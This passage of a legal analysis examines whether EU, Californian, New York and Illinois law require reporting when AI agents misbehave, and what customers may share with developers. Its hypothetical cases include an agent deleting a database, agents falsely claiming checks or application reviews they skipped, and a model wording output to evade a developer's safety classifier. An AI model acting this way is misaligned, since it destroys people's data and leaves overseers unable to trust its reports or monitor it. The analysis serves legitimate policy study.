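Privacy promises, trade secrets and the risk of a lawsuit give customers reason to hold back such a file. A customer can remove identifying details and share the rest with a small investigation team under an agreement that forbids training on it. For files that are still too sensitive to share, the developer could send a test for the customer to run and receive only the results, or let a cleared investigator inspect the file on the customer's premises.

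These arrangements work best if the customer and developer settle them before an incident. They could agree on which flags require a reply, who may approve releasing a transcript and how quickly the developer must respond. The insurer would then have a named team to contact and would know what to preserve. It could include the same terms in its contract with the agent's supplier, so that the supplier would have to pass reports on.

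## Does the law require anyone to report?

A business that has not agreed in advance to report misbehavior to the developer has to do so only if a law requires it. No AI law now in force in the EU or California clearly requires it. From December 2027 the EU will require some deployers to report serious incidents, though often to a company other than the model's developer. The US state laws require developers to report, and in California the reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident.

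Two invented cases help test these laws. In the first, an agent under ZDR deletes a company's customer database. In the second, an agent tells staff that it carried out checks it had skipped, but nobody suffers a measurable loss.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. The Act defines the "provider" of such a system as the company that makes it and sells it, or puts it into use, under its own name, even if another company trained the underlying model. If a bank builds a credit-scoring agent on Claude, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of the system, while Anthropic is the provider only of the model.

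Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system while they use it. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, even before any harm occurs. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first and then the authorities. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another firm, Freshfields, says that the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

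These reports may never reach the company that trained the model. A bank that bought its agent from a software company has to tell that company, while a bank that built its own reports to the authorities because it has no separate provider to tell. These rules don't require anyone to inform the model's developer in either case, unless the developer also made the high-risk system. The US reporting rule for hospitals is stricter, because hospitals must report serious injuries from medical devices to the manufacturer.

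Many agents also fall outside the high-risk rules. A coding agent does not become high-risk merely because it can delete a database. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health cover, so the hypothetical home insurer's claims agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deployers' duties begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

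The articles on providers' monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for incident reports. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty is formally in force but probably does not cover any systems yet.

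Some agents may be exempt even after that. If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the Act will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Replacing the model inside an agent might count as a significant change, which would bring many agents under the Act, but the amended text does not settle this.

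### What counts as serious, and when the clock starts

Providers have to report only serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition, an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
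- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that lies about its work is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, and the draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. But the lie is reportable only if it leads to one of these harms. The draft also limits the third item to large-scale interference with rights, such as a recruitment system that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity.

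Whether deleting a database counts depends on what was in it and whether the company can restore it. At a company that runs critical infrastructure, permanently losing essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, could make a disruption irreversible. Elsewhere, the company would have to show serious harm to property. Under the draft, the relevant factors are whether the property can still serve its purpose, whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. The damage must also exceed 5% of the property's purchase price. A customer database usually has no purchase price, and the draft does not explain how to apply the test to data.

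The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or reasonably likely did. The provider normally has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. It has two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement of EU law. It can send an incomplete report first. It does not need a transcript proving that the model was at fault, so a provider whose engineers are only fairly sure of the cause might still have to report.

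All of these periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it is not entirely clear whose knowledge matters. Suppose a bank learns of an incident on June 1 and tells the software company on June 11. Under the 15-day limit, the company has five days left to report if the period started when the bank found out, or 15 if it started when the company did. The second reading seems more likely, because the company could not have reported an incident it did not know about, and the draft guidance mentions only the provider when it explains this limit. The deployer's knowledge would then matter when the deployer has to report in the provider's place.

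After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident and assess the risk. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later judgment about the cause. The draft counts configuration changes and modified log files as such alterations. A company may want to rewrite the agent's instructions right after an incident, but it would have to inform the authorities before doing so as part of its investigation.

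### A duty to look for problems

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so they cannot simply wait for complaints. Of all these laws, it comes closest to requiring providers to look for problems.

Article 72 applies to the company that made the system, however, and lets that company choose its sources. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from elsewhere, and the article does not entitle the company to deployers' conversations. If a developer sold a high-risk recruitment tool under ZDR, it would need some other way to monitor the tool, such as test results or figures that customers calculate from their own logs. It could probably comply without reading any transcripts, but storing nothing would not excuse it from monitoring. The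 Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan.

Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs and data protection law does not provide otherwise. This rule would have preserved the hypothetical insurer's logs until the first complaint arrived, but event logs do not necessarily contain the prompts and outputs a researcher would need.

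### Developers of the most capable models

A separate part of the Act applies directly to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whether or not a customer's use is high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces these developers' duty to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

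This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent developers its first formal questions on August 24. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

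"Keep track of" must mean more than reporting the incidents a developer happens to hear about, or the phrase would add nothing to "report". But Article 55 does not specify how a developer should keep track or mention storing customers' conversations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code's methods for finding serious incidents include checking outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, and making it easier for users and companies that build on the model to report incidents by telling them which channels exist. A developer could do both of these while offering ZDR.

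The Code also sets deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer might therefore read a news story about a deleted database and have no deadline yet, because the story doesn't name the model.

On this reading, a developer has to build a reasonable system for hearing about incidents but does not have to read its ZDR traffic. The AI Office could take a stricter view and ask, for example, how many serious incidents the developer had learned of from ZDR customers and what it had done to make reporting possible for them. If its coding agent's feedback command does not work under ZDR, that would weaken the developer's answer.

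The July amendments also let the AI Office order companies to retain data needed to check compliance. This power covers AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office could perhaps use this power to make a developer store data from its own coding agent despite a ZDR agreement, but normally could not use it for an insurer's own agent. An order also cannot recover text that a developer has already discarded.

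Lawyers are still working out how much Article 55 covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so reporting in doubtful cases carries less legal risk than it might seem. Hugging Face noticed the damage from the attack and could complain, but if an agent causes harm inside a ZDR customer's systems, the developer may have nothing to report because it doesn't know about the harm.

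### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
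- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime the model commits autonomously, or loss of control. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

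The developer has 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident" in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A developer that first learns of an incident from a lawsuit eleven months later still has the full 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 does not require a developer to search for incidents. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer could write that it relies on classifiers and voluntary reports. If it promised more, the state could enforce that promise.

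If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, developers have a reason not to look too closely. But running it from the incident itself would penalize them for missing deadlines they had no way of knowing about, and might lead them to abolish ZDR. A compromise would run the deadline from when a developer has enough information to suspect an incident, and separately require it to maintain a working channel for business customers to report incidents.

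Deployers have no duty to report under SB 53. They can report voluntarily, because the state must offer a reporting mechanism to the public as well as to developers, as Sidley notes. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That list does not include the developer, so a business that wants its model fixed should also write to the developer. According to CalMatters (2025), other businesses cannot get the reports through public records requests, but the state will publish a summary each year from 2027.

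New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The shorter limit speeds up reports of known incidents but doesn't help developers discover unknown ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Both laws, like California's, are aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models, so an insurer or bank that only uses one should not expect a duty to report under them.

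### The two cases

The table shows how each law applies to the deleted database and the skipped checks. The entries for New York and Illinois are based on the assumption that those states count much the same kinds of harm as California.

| Law | The agent deletes a customer database | The agent deceives staff without measurable loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Reportable if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious; the deployer tells the provider, then the authorities | No serious incident, but a deployer must report a suspected risk to health, safety or rights |
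| EU Article 55 | The developer must report if the harm is serious and it learns of it | Probably not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable, short of a catastrophe | Not reportable, because the agent deceived the customer and not the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

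The high-risk rules can require a report in the second case even if it doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident. If a recruitment agent claims to have read 500 applications but skipped 200, the employer may have good reason to think that the agent endangers applicants' right to equal treatment. From December 2027, the employer would then have to stop using the agent and tell the company that made it, even if nobody could prove a loss. The employer would normally have no such duty if a coding agent made the same kind of false claim about software tests.

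California's fourth category could apply if a model under ZDR deliberately worded its output to get past the developer's safety classifier. However, the developer would have to discover this, and the behavior would have to materially increase catastrophic risk. An agent that hides a skipped check from an insurer's claims staff neither evades the developer's classifier nor materially increases catastrophic risk.

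Other laws may require someone to report the deleted database. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the accidental destruction of personal data can be a data breach, which a company must normally report to its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. Banks and operators of critical infrastructure have their own incident-reporting rules. Where those rules are equivalent to the AI Act's, the Act's reporting duty for listed high-risk systems covers only breaches of fundamental rights. These reports go to regulators, so the authorities may know about an incident months before the model's developer does.

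### What a deployer may pass on

A deployer can usually meet a duty to report without handing over a transcript. Article 26 requires it to inform the provider of a serious incident, and that notice may take only a few sentences. Sharing the conversations that would help researchers most is therefore usually voluntary.

The July amendments to the AI Act state that EU privacy law applies to personal data processed under the Act and that, with limited exceptions, the Act does not affect the GDPR. But the GDPR allows a company to process personal data when necessary to meet a legal obligation. A bank could therefore include a customer's details in a mandatory report if the report would make no sense without them, but it could not attach a month of unrelated conversations.

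For a voluntary report, the bank needs another legal ground. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in getting a dangerous fault fixed and that this outweighs the effect on its customers. That argument is easier to make for ten redacted lines than for a full transcript, and health data needs a further justification. The developer normally handles prompts on the bank's behalf, but if it studies a transcript to improve its own model, it probably becomes responsible for that use in its own right. If the developer is outside the EU, the bank also needs a lawful way to transfer the data.

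Replacing names with consistent false ones reduces these problems but doesn't always remove them, because the remaining details may still identify someone. The standard checklist for de-identifying records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also requires a hospital to remove every date connected with a patient except the year. If an agent had altered treatment dates, following the checklist would remove the evidence. The hospital could instead have an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or recreate the failure with invented patients.

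Confidentiality clauses also limit reporting. A contract cannot cancel a legal duty, and many clauses expressly allow legally required disclosures. But that exception does not cover voluntary reports, and most misbehavior falls below the thresholds for mandatory reporting. An insurer that has promised a corporate client never to share its documents would break that promise by sending them to a developer. It might be freer to give them to a regulator that demanded them, since the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, but the regulator could not then simply forward them to the developer.

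A business can deal with this when it signs its contracts by asking clients for permission to share redacted transcripts with the model's developer to investigate a fault. Without such a clause, the insurer may need permission from every client whose documents appear in the transcript.
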